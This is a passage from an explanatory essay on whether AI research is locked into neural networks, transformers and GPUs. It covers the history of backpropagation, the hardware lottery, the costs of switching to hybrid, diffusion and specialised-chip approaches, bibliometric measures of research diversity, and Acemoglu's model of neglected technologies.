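Here s′ is the slope of the curve. The result is how fast, and in which direction, the error changes as w increases, so the training program moves w slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output one layer at a time and finds the correction for every weight in a single pass.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates early versions of backpropagation to 1963 and 1976. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun was using it to read handwritten digits.

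Enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s, partly because networks with many layers were difficult to train. Most researchers calculated each unit's output using a curve whose slope is never more than 1/4, and the correction to an early weight is multiplied by such a slope for every layer between that weight and the output. With ten such layers and connecting weights near 1, this shrinks the correction to at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers hardly learned. Smaller networks had practical uses, such as reading cheques for banks. But other methods, especially support vector machines, often did as well on the small data sets of the time and had a clearer mathematical basis. According to the BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*, Hinton worked for years on the "lunatic fringe" of AI.

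### The Canadian programme of 2004

Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds long-term research, offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR (2024), he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the organisation in 2004 to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The programme aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build computers that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years, and LeCun was another early member.

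CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years, when hardly any other organisation was backing this research. One million dollars a year could support a network of scientists because the members already had university posts. They also had time to pursue ideas that might fail. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR funds its programmes for five years and renews most of them at least once, mainly with money from Canadian governments.

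CIFAR's programme helped preserve a group of people who knew how to train neural networks and could teach others. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that training a deep network one layer at a time could get around the problem of shrinking corrections, which revived interest in neural networks. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever later built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Some of this work might have continued without CIFAR, since the leading members had other jobs and could apply for other grants. Research Money describes the programme as CIFAR's most notable success, so its results don't show what such funding usually achieves.

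### How chips for video games changed what was practical

A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result. An ordinary processor, or CPU, does only a few at a time and loses time fetching numbers from memory. A GPU can do hundreds at once because it was designed for drawing video games, which involves repeating the same simple calculations for many points on the screen.

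Engineers tried to build special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker attributes the chips' failure largely to the cost of designing each new version without a mass market. Gamers later provided a mass market for GPUs, and researchers began training neural networks on them in about 2004. The chipmaker Nvidia made this much easier in 2007 by releasing CUDA, software that let programmers run general calculations on a GPU without rewriting them as graphics operations.

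In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.3 million photographs. Its top-5 error on images from the 2010 contest was 18.9 percent, considerably better than earlier methods. In the 2012 contest, they combined several networks and got 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training one network took five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a model sold to gamers for about $500 each.

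Hooker gives another example of how well GPUs suited the work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The second team's paper mentions three machines, but even that is far less hardware than the Google team used.

Hooker calls this kind of luck a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Symbolic AI had benefited earlier, because CPUs handle long chains of varied instructions well and because the languages LISP and Prolog were designed for logical expressions. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, adds that the lottery can speed up research as well as delay it, because people concentrate on what already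 works, and cites the 2012 result as an example.

At least before 2012, the lottery differed from the lock-in that Arthur described. Nvidia's early GPUs happened to suit neural networks, but the company had not designed them for that use, so the advantage did not come from earlier adoption. After 2012, the success of neural networks began to shape the design of new chips, which in turn contributed to further success.

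### Would more money have helped?

A rival explanation is that neural networks could not succeed until computation became cheap. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers an understanding of chess. Search and learning later succeeded in Go, as did learning from large amounts of data in speech recognition and vision. Sutton does not discuss funding for neural networks, but his argument suggests that extra money in 1970 would have achieved little.

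A rough calculation supports this for the early decades. If the price of computation halved every two years, the six-day training run of 2012 would have taken about 49,000 years on equally expensive equipment in 1969, 135 years in 1986, and just over six months in 2002. The true figures were probably higher, because GPUs improved on this kind of work faster than the trend. In a comment on the forum post *The Perceptron Controversy*, a reader argues that special chips for neural networks would also have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon 20 years earlier. There was also too little data. Researchers assembled ImageNet from photographs on the web and paid people online to label them, which would have been impossible in the 1980s.

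But hardware does not explain why backpropagation took so long to catch on, since the 1986 demonstrations included small tasks, such as exclusive-or, that computers of the 1970s could have handled. Paul Werbos had discussed using the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it drew little response. If ARPA had supported even a few neural network groups in the 1970s, someone might well have seen the method's importance sooner. This is the best evidence that lock-in caused some of the delay, although earlier work on backpropagation might not have brought the 2012 result forward by much.

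Running an old network on new equipment can help separate the causes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, compared with three days on the original computer. Adding later techniques then cut its errors by about 60 percent with the same training data. Faster hardware therefore greatly expanded what researchers could try, but better ideas also mattered, and more people working on neural networks might have found some of those ideas earlier.

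If ARPA's preference for symbolic AI was the main obstacle, neural networks should have advanced much faster in countries where ARPA had less influence. Research on them was relatively strong in Europe in the 1970s, yet deep networks for recognising images broke through there at about the same time as in North America, and on the same kind of hardware. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won image-recognition contests with networks trained on GPUs. This favours hardware and missing ideas as the explanation, though European budgets were also much smaller than ARPA's.

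Researchers switched quickly once the practical obstacles had gone. CUDA appeared in 2007 and ImageNet in 2009, and within a few years of the 2012 contest most computer vision researchers were using neural networks. Lock-in was therefore probably weak by then. A researcher could try the approach with a gaming card, free software and a few months of study, and could abandon older methods without writing off a data centre.

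## Transformers and GPUs: how costly it would be to change the design

Computer vision researchers who switched to neural networks after 2012 had little equipment to write off. Replacing the transformer today could cost far more, because chipmakers have spent years speeding up the calculations it needs, and programmers have rewritten its software for each new chip. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) describes improvements in AI hardware and software as reinforcing each other, which is a form of increasing returns. But the cost depends on the replacement, since some alternatives need only new software while others would need new chips.

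### Why transformers suit GPUs

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A transformer layer multiplies these lists by tables of weights to produce a "query", a "key" and a "value" for every token. It then compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and uses the resulting scores to mix their values. Engineers call this step attention. If Q, K and V are the tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, then:

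Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.4, 1 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 9.4. The first token's value makes up about 79 percent of the mixture, and the other two about 11 percent each.

Comparing queries with keys and mixing the values are both done by matrix multiplication, which multiplies whole tables of numbers. Most of the rest of the layer is matrix multiplication too. During training the computer has the full text in advance, so it can process all the tokens at once. The recurrent networks that came before transformers had to read one token at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports that matrix multiplications made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic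 in a layer of BERT, an early transformer, but only 61 percent of the running time. Moving numbers in and out of memory took up much of the remaining time.

In May 2017 Nvidia announced its first chip with Tensor Cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. The transformer appeared a month later, so Nvidia must have designed these units for earlier neural networks. The transformer was therefore partly lucky to suit the available hardware, which Hooker calls winning the hardware lottery. Nvidia designed later chips more deliberately for transformers. Its H100 of 2022 has a "Transformer Engine" that can use 8-bit numbers, and the H100's Blackwell successors can use 4-bit numbers. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits.

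Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. According to *MpFA* (2026), this limits rounding errors, but the chip has to move the scale factors along with the data.

Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't suit attention perfectly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but improved the units that calculate softmax's exponentials by less, so those units now limit how fast attention runs. Nvidia has specialised its chips mainly for matrix multiplication, which many model designs other than the transformer can also use.

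### How software widened the lead

For a text of 32,768 tokens, a full table of attention scores has about a billion entries and takes up 2 gigabytes. Each layer produces many such tables, and a simple program writes every one to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, never stores the whole table. It works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory on the chip. Softmax normally needs all the scores in a row before it can calculate any share, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales its earlier results whenever a larger score appears.

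Engineers have to redo much of this work for each generation of chips. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia report in *AVO* that FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, each took months of manual tuning for Blackwell. They then had an AI agent work on attention for seven days, and its program ran up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN. At its best it reached about 74 percent of the chip's theoretical top speed. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report a version that beats FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 percent across 24 tests.

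A new design has to compete with attention's highly tuned software. Suppose it needs half as much arithmetic as attention, but its untuned software reaches only 25 percent of the chip's top speed. It would take 0.5/0.25 = 2 units of time, while attention at 74 percent would take 1/0.74 = 1.35. The new design would take almost 50 percent longer, although it could be twice as fast as attention with equally good software. Few engineers will spend months tuning a design that hardly anyone uses, so it may never get that software.

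### A new layer on the same chips

The cheapest change is to replace some of the attention layers and keep everything else. This could reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. With attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, and the model has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in memory.

Linear attention replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size, S. For each new token, the layer adds the token's value v to the table under its key k, and then uses the query q to read out a result y:

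Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  yₜ = Sₜqₜ

Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, also fade old entries and erase what the table held under a similar key. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, come from a different branch of mathematics but work in much the same way. But a fixed table can't hold every detail of a long text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find information in texts of about 32,000 tokens. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, scored 4.7 out of 100. Their own model, which has some attention layers and was about equal in size and amount of training, scored 86.4.

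Mamba's designers have also had to adapt it to GPUs. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mamba-2 gave up some of the original Mamba's flexibility for a simpler calculation that could run on Tensor Cores, which made training faster. Mamba-3 recovers some of that flexibility. When a model writes text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so Mamba-3 can do up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 in about the same time. With 1.5 billion weights, its best version scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on a set of language tests.

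Most models that use linear layers are hybrids, which also have some attention layers, often one for every three linear ones. *Complex KDA* (2026) measured how badly different designs predicted new text and found a loss of 2.137 for an improved transformer, 2.105 for a model with only linear layers and 2.097 for a hybrid. The gap of 0.04 between the transformer and the hybrid means that the hybrid typically gave the correct next token about 4 percent more probability.

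Merrill and colleagues ran one of the largest controlled tests. They trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights in nearly the same way as an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and at about the same speed. The hybrid needed 49 percent fewer training tokens to match the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Running the finished hybrid was harder. The standard serving software introduced small numerical errors that built up in the linear layers and sharply lowered test scores. Turning off one of the software's optimisations fixed the errors, but cut the hybrid's output to between 0.5 and 0.9 times the transformer's. Storing the layers' memory at higher precision also restored the scores and let the team turn the optimisation back on, so the drop in output looks temporary. After further training, the hybrid still did worse on difficult mathematics. Merrill and colleagues have not yet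 tested whether changing the design affects safety.

The Chinese company MiniMax met similar problems on a larger scale. It released a hybrid in January 2025, but went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, recalls that the hybrid had looked just as good on the benchmarks of the time. Its weakness in reasoning that takes several steps became obvious only in larger models. Finding such a flaw is a switching cost too, since it may take a very expensive training run. Sun also listed three gaps in the software for linear attention:

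- storing its memory at low precision
- reusing work on text that many requests have in common
- using a quick method to draft several tokens for the main model to check

Other developers made progress on the first two problems within a year. *LeapQuant* (2026) stores the memory at lower precision and speeds up several hybrids by roughly 20 percent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote new code for reusing shared text when it released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. The company's paper, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the others it tested. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best models, and the weaknesses that MiniMax and Merrill's team found are probably not inherent in the design.

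Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of a 48-billion-weight model that Moonshot had released the year before. Its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps linear attention in those 69 layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each token draws on at most 2,048 selected positions.

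Raschka also keeps a gallery of model designs, nearly all for models that anyone can download. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count of its 101 entries, lists 15 that combine attention with linear attention, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Another seven use Mamba or similar layers, including several of Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 models. Only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so hybrids may be more or less common among those.

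Developers may not even have to train a hybrid from scratch. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) describes a method that converts trained transformers into hybrids for particular tasks. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, layer type and task, the hybrid did about as well as the original or better. But conversion doesn't always work. When Sun's team limited some layers of a trained model to nearby text, the model's performance on long texts dropped noticeably.

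By May 2026, MiniMax had changed direction again and was preparing a model with sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. It had used or announced three kinds of attention in about a year and a half, so its earlier choices probably hadn't locked it in.

### A new training method on the same chips

Text diffusion models change how a network learns and writes, but usually keep the transformer itself. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them at once over several rounds. An ordinary language model loads its weights from memory for each new token, so a GPU's arithmetic units are often idle. A diffusion model gives those units more work each time it loads the weights. But it may need many rounds,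 and it is harder to reuse earlier calculations because the surrounding text keeps changing.

In May 2025 Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that wrote 1,479 tokens a second. By Google's figures, it roughly matched a small conventional model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on several coding tests, but scored 40 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 57 percent for Flash-Lite. The same year, the startup Inception began selling Mercury, a line of diffusion models for programming.

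Trying a diffusion language model on a modest scale is fairly cheap. Researchers in China trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, in about 130,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $260,000 at $2 an hour. Dream 7B started from the weights of an existing transformer and needed only about 25,000 GPU-hours, or $50,000 at the same price. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and a diffusion model that could compete with the best models would cost far more, but a developer could use the same data centre for it as for a transformer.

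### Approaches that need different chips

Switching costs are much higher for an approach that doesn't rely on dense matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies every entry in a table even if most are zero. In a spiking network, for example, artificial neurons are active only when their inputs change, as in the brain. If 5 percent of the neurons are active at a given moment, a chip that calculates only their effects does a twentieth of the work that a GPU does using dense multiplication. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) says that spiking networks never caught on in machine learning largely because they are difficult to run on standard hardware.

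Specialised chips for spiking neural networks exist. In 2024 Intel announced a research system called Hala Point, with 1,152 chips and up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons. But there is much less software for such chips than for GPUs, and no spiking network has come close to matching the best language models. Hooker estimates that developing a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Compilers, libraries and large training runs would add to that cost.

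The British company Graphcore raised about $700 million for processors that could handle irregular calculations better than GPUs. It struggled to find customers, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. The approaches its chips might have helped may still be good, but as with the rival reactors, someone would have to pay for large trials to find out. Most companies working on world models don't depend on new kinds of chips, because their systems also run on GPUs.

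### Chips built only for transformers

Some companies are betting that transformers will remain dominant. In June 2024 the American startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, along with $120 million in new funding. Etched hoped to fit more matrix-multiplication units on the chip by removing the circuits that other kinds of model need. It said a server with eight Sohu chips could replace 160 Nvidia H100s. It also said the chip could not run recurrent networks or older image-recognition networks.

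Such a chip is a specific asset, so its value depends on how long the transformer lasts. Suppose a dollar spent on these chips buys k times as much work as a dollar spent on GPUs if transformers remain in use, and nothing if they don't. The special chip is the better purchase if the probability p that they remain in use satisfies:

k × p > 1, or p > 1/k

If the chip's advantage over GPUs were 20-fold, a buyer would need only a 5 percent chance that the transformer lasts. If better GPUs had cut the advantage to 1.5-fold by the time the chip went on sale, the buyer would need at least a 67 percent chance. The transformer would have to last only as long as the chips, perhaps five years. But hybrids spread among downloadable models in about two years, and their linear layers are a kind of recurrent network. Unless Etched made the chip flexible enough to run those layers, it could lose customers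 even though most of the transformer survives.

In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas went further and announced a chip with the weights of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The company said it could adapt the design to another model in about two months by changing only two layers of the chip. That makes the next batch less risky, but doesn't help anyone who has already bought chips for a model they no longer want.

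AI may also make specialised chips cheaper to design. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 designed a chip for a very small model in 48 hours, although the chip has run only in simulation and uses an old manufacturing process. Cheaper design would make it easier to try unusual approaches, but finished chips would be just as hard to repurpose.

### Is the whole field locked in?

Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that sharing one design helps researchers, since someone who works on images can now borrow methods from a paper about language. But they argue that this unification makes research heavily path dependent, for two reasons. First, researchers have spent years building software for neural networks and learning how to make them work, so anyone who tries something else has worse tools, fewer ideas to build on and less chance of recognition. Second, the field reached its present position partly by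 accident, through hardware lotteries and flawed benchmarks. They note that in one area of image recognition, a decade of apparent progress nearly vanished once researchers allowed for increased compute.

They conclude that the field may be neglecting better approaches, and that the only way to find out would be to invest similar amounts in the alternatives. They also think that relying on one design is harmful even if the transformer is the best one. Scientists can be more confident in a result if several different methods agree on it, which is harder to check when everyone uses the same method. And if many employers rely on similar models, someone wrongly rejected by one employer may be rejected by the others too. In a later paper, *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) add that benchmarks and the dominant types of model can reinforce each other. In MiniMax's case, however,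 the benchmarks of the time made its hybrid look better than it was.

The spread of hybrids is good evidence against part of this argument. Linear attention had less mature software and no special hardware, yet within a few years developers were using it in some of the largest downloadable models. It runs on GPUs, as do diffusion models and older image-recognition networks. One of Fishman and Hancox-Li's own examples also suggests that switching can require little investment. When researchers gave those older networks some of the engineering improvements introduced with transformers, they became competitive again.

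AI agents are also making it easier to tune software for a new design. Chen and colleagues' agent made Gated DeltaNet run up to 4.1 times as fast as it does with a widely used library, and Moonshot AI used an early version of Kimi K3 for most of its own tuning. This could weaken one of the transformer's main advantages, because a rival design could get fast software without first attracting many users. But Chen's agent had Nvidia's manuals and existing programs to work from, and an unfamiliar kind of chip would have far less such material.

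Hybrids are a small departure, however, because they are still neural networks that learn by backpropagation, predict the next token and run on GPUs. Fishman and Hancox-Li were also concerned about methods outside deep learning, such as Bayesian statistics, and we can infer little about those from the success of linear attention. The evidence for lock-in is therefore weak for the transformer's individual layers and stronger for dense matrix multiplication, because a rival that doesn't use it needs new chips and software before anyone can test it on a large scale.

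## What AI researchers study: measuring whether the field has narrowed

A new approach to AI needs researchers before it needs chips, so if nearly everyone works on the dominant approach, a better one may go unnoticed for years, as backpropagation did in the 1970s. In a paper released in 2020 and revised in 2022, Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was becoming less varied. Others have since counted the topics of AI papers up to 2026. On balance, the results point to some concentration, but counting topics may not show whether researchers on different topics all use the same approach.

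### Three measures of diversity

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. Authors choose a subject category for each paper, and about 89,000 papers were in the four categories that clearly belong to AI. To find AI papers in other categories, such as a physics paper that uses a neural network, the team listed words that were unusually common in the four categories, added words that appear in similar contexts, and included any other paper that used enough of them. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an OECD essay on the results, puts the total number of AI papers at around 100,000.

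A program then sorted the vocabulary into topics by grouping words that often occur in the same abstracts. One topic contains "recommendation", "items" and "recommender systems". The program found 750 topics, and the team removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

The team measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly research is spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. If p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between two topics, from 0 to 1, then:

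D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of different topics and counts each pair twice, once in each order. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers. With only three topics, the calculation is short:

| Three topics | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, all distances 1 | 2 × (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) | 0.67 |
| Shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, all distances 1 | 2 × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01) | 0.34 |
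| Equal shares, but two of the topics only 0.2 apart | 2 × (0.2/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) | 0.49 |

Balance does not depend on distance, so it would be the same in the first and third cases. Weitzman diversity would be the same in the first and second because it does not depend on shares.

### A plateau after 2017

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and more smoothly. One version of it fell in 2020, but the data for that year stop in August. Topics in computer vision and language gained share over the period, while symbolic methods and statistical methods outside deep learning lost share.

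Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of an AI paper, a different program for finding topics, and an equal number of papers from each year. The last test matters because 60 percent of their AI papers appeared after 2018, so recent topics could have dominated the results. Each time, diversity rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated or, in some cases, declined, although results from the Weitzman measure of diversity were less consistent. The topics also moved closer together. Getting from one topic to another through topics that shared papers took an average of 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 and 5.2 in 2019–2020.

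A plateau is weaker evidence than a narrowing. The OECD essay still describes it as notable, because one might have expected such a large increase in papers to widen the range of techniques and uses. The team rescaled each measure by its own variation over time, so their graphs show when diversity rose or stalled but not how large the changes were.

### Companies and universities

Companies made up about a tenth of the organisations listed on AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 AI papers with at least one author employed by a company and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They dealt more often with language, vision, advertising and speeding up calculations on GPUs, and less often with health, ethics and techniques outside deep learning.

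The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them over 2018–2020, allowing for how many papers each produced. Companies again tended to be narrower, but only three of the twelve estimates for balance and Rao-Stirling diversity are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. The typical organisation's research became, if anything, slightly more varied over these years. The field as a whole can still stagnate if organisations branch out into the same topics.

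Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Company papers still received about 2.1 times as many after the researchers allowed for year, topic and number of institutions. About 60 percent of company papers also had a university author, and the universities that worked most with companies were among the most cited. These results fit the idea that companies steer the field, but companies may also seek out researchers who are already influential. The researchers do not claim to have shown which explanation is right.

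Since then, companies' share of published research seems to have fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent by 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five conferences from 2014 to 2024, also finds a recent decline in the share of papers with industry authors. But *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the number and proportion of papers written jointly by companies and universities have increased since 2017 and 2018.

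Companies can publish a smaller share of papers without doing less research. According to the United Nations University, industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. Published papers are therefore becoming a poorer record of what companies study, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the unpublished work is more or less varied than the published work.

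### What newer studies of topics found

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and close to 1 if one topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues consider this consistent with Klinger's result, but Klinger's team found diversity still rising strongly between 2012 and 2017. The two teams used different collections of papers, so the timing may depend on which papers one counts.

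Zhou and colleagues also found that countries specialise. China publishes an unusually large share of its papers on computer vision and Japan on robotics, while the United States covers a wider range. Countries are most likely to take up topics close to those they already do well, so their research is path dependent. But because they started with different strengths, this may also preserve some variety worldwide.

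In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scientific terms overlapped between pairs of papers in the same discipline, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The average overlap hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it rose at a nearly constant rate, though slightly more slowly since 2021, and the team attributes this to deep learning and generative AI.

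This result covers all of computer science, which becomes more uniform when a database specialist takes up language models, even if AI research is as varied as before. Standard wording and layout can also make papers seem more alike. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to grow much more alike after 2022, but much of the change disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions. In computer science, the share of papers that follow a common order of seven sections rose from 1 to 19 percent, which may account for a little of the trend.

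*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded the opposite, that AI research is broadening. The team used a language model to label the topics of 13,388 papers that were popular between May 2023 and April 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research. Topic diversity, measured by Shannon entropy, stayed at around 7.9 bits, the score that about 240 equally common topics would produce. New topics kept appearing, up to 408 in a month.

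A flat score is better evidence of stability than of broadening, and some of the new topics may be new names for old ones. Larger samples usually contain more rare topics, and the number of papers grew from 259 in the first month to 923 in October 2025, so a score that didn't rise could hide a slight concentration. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the topics of papers at AI conferences, shows steady growth in work on language models, and concludes that research is concentrating on fewer themes.

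Du and colleagues also looked at changes within topics. In research on diffusion models, which generate images and video, transformers have been replacing an older network design called the U-Net. A count of topics would show no loss of diversity, although two fields that once used different designs now share one. This seriously limits the use of topic counts for judging lock-in, because research could cover as many subjects as ever while nearly all of it came to depend on transformers and GPUs.

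### Why researchers may neglect a reserve technology

Research can become concentrated even if every researcher chooses sensibly. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, models a scientist who divides their time between two technologies. One, like petrol cars, is already on sale. The other, like electric cars before there was a market for them, earns nothing unless buyers' needs change.

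Suppose that an improvement to either technology earns the scientist 1 in each period when it is on sale. There is a 50 percent chance that buyers will have switched to the reserve by the next period. There is also an 80 percent chance that somebody else will have improved on the scientist's work by then and taken the sales. Society benefits from that later improvement, which is worth 1.5, but the scientist does not. A success is then worth:

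| | To the scientist | To society |
|---|---|---|
| Current technology | 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.7 |
| Reserve technology | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 0.7 |

How the scientist should divide their time depends on how much each extra hour helps. Suppose the chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent, so that a quarter of the time gives a 50 percent chance. If a is the value of success with the current technology, b is the value of success with the reserve, and x is the share of time spent on the reserve, the expected gain is:

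a√(1 − x) + b√x

This is greatest when x = b²/(a² + b²). The scientist's best choice is to spend 0.8 percent of their time on the reserve, but 14.5 percent would be best for society. If nobody could improve on the scientist's work, both figures would be 10 percent. Fast progress by others therefore makes the reserve less attractive to the scientist and more valuable to everyone else.

The limits of patents partly answer Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that anyone who knows of a better technology can profit from it. A patent lasts only twenty years, and a sufficiently inventive later product can build on it without paying its owner. In AI, researchers publish many of their ideas and rivals improve on them within months, so whoever develops a reserve approach may capture little of its eventual value.

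The argument depends heavily on how likely a switch is. If the chance were 5 percent instead of 50, society would also want the scientist to spend less than 0.1 percent of their time on the reserve. Acemoglu's model therefore supports more work on other approaches to AI only if there is a reasonable chance that the present one will run into trouble. Acemoglu also warns that even several cases in which a neglected technology would have been useful don't show that it was a good bet at the time.

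Acemoglu suggests that differences between researchers can make up some of the shortfall. Some will work on the reserve because they enjoy it, are better at it or think a switch is more likely than their colleagues do. Hinton and the few others who stayed with neural networks fit this description. But in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that scientific institutions discourage such people, because training teaches existing methods, funders want early results and prizes go to those who solve recognised problems. Mabrok concludes that today's science is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced. That is plausible but very hard to test, because nobody can compare today's science with the science that never developed.

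### Do AI tools widen or narrow the search?

Scientists increasingly use AI in their research, which could affect the range of subjects they study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature published in early 2026. They used one language model to identify 310,957 papers that relied on AI, and another to place papers on a map where similar subjects lie close together. Samples of papers that relied on AI covered 4.63 percent less of the map than samples of other papers.

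Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, so they have a strong personal reason to keep using it. They tended to use it on subjects with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues worry that this draws attention away from questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

They say the range of topics that scientists study has shrunk, but they compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. Only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI, and if scientists wrote these in addition to their other work, the overall range may not have shrunk at all. The study also leaves out computer science, mostly covers methods older than language models, and cannot establish cause and effect. Bekkerman and colleagues found few breaks in long-term trends after language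 models came into wide use, which suggests any effect on the breadth of science is still small.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that the topics of papers became more concentrated from 2010 to 2025, while the sources those papers cited remained more wide-ranging. Researchers may therefore still come across distant ideas even if they write about narrower subjects.

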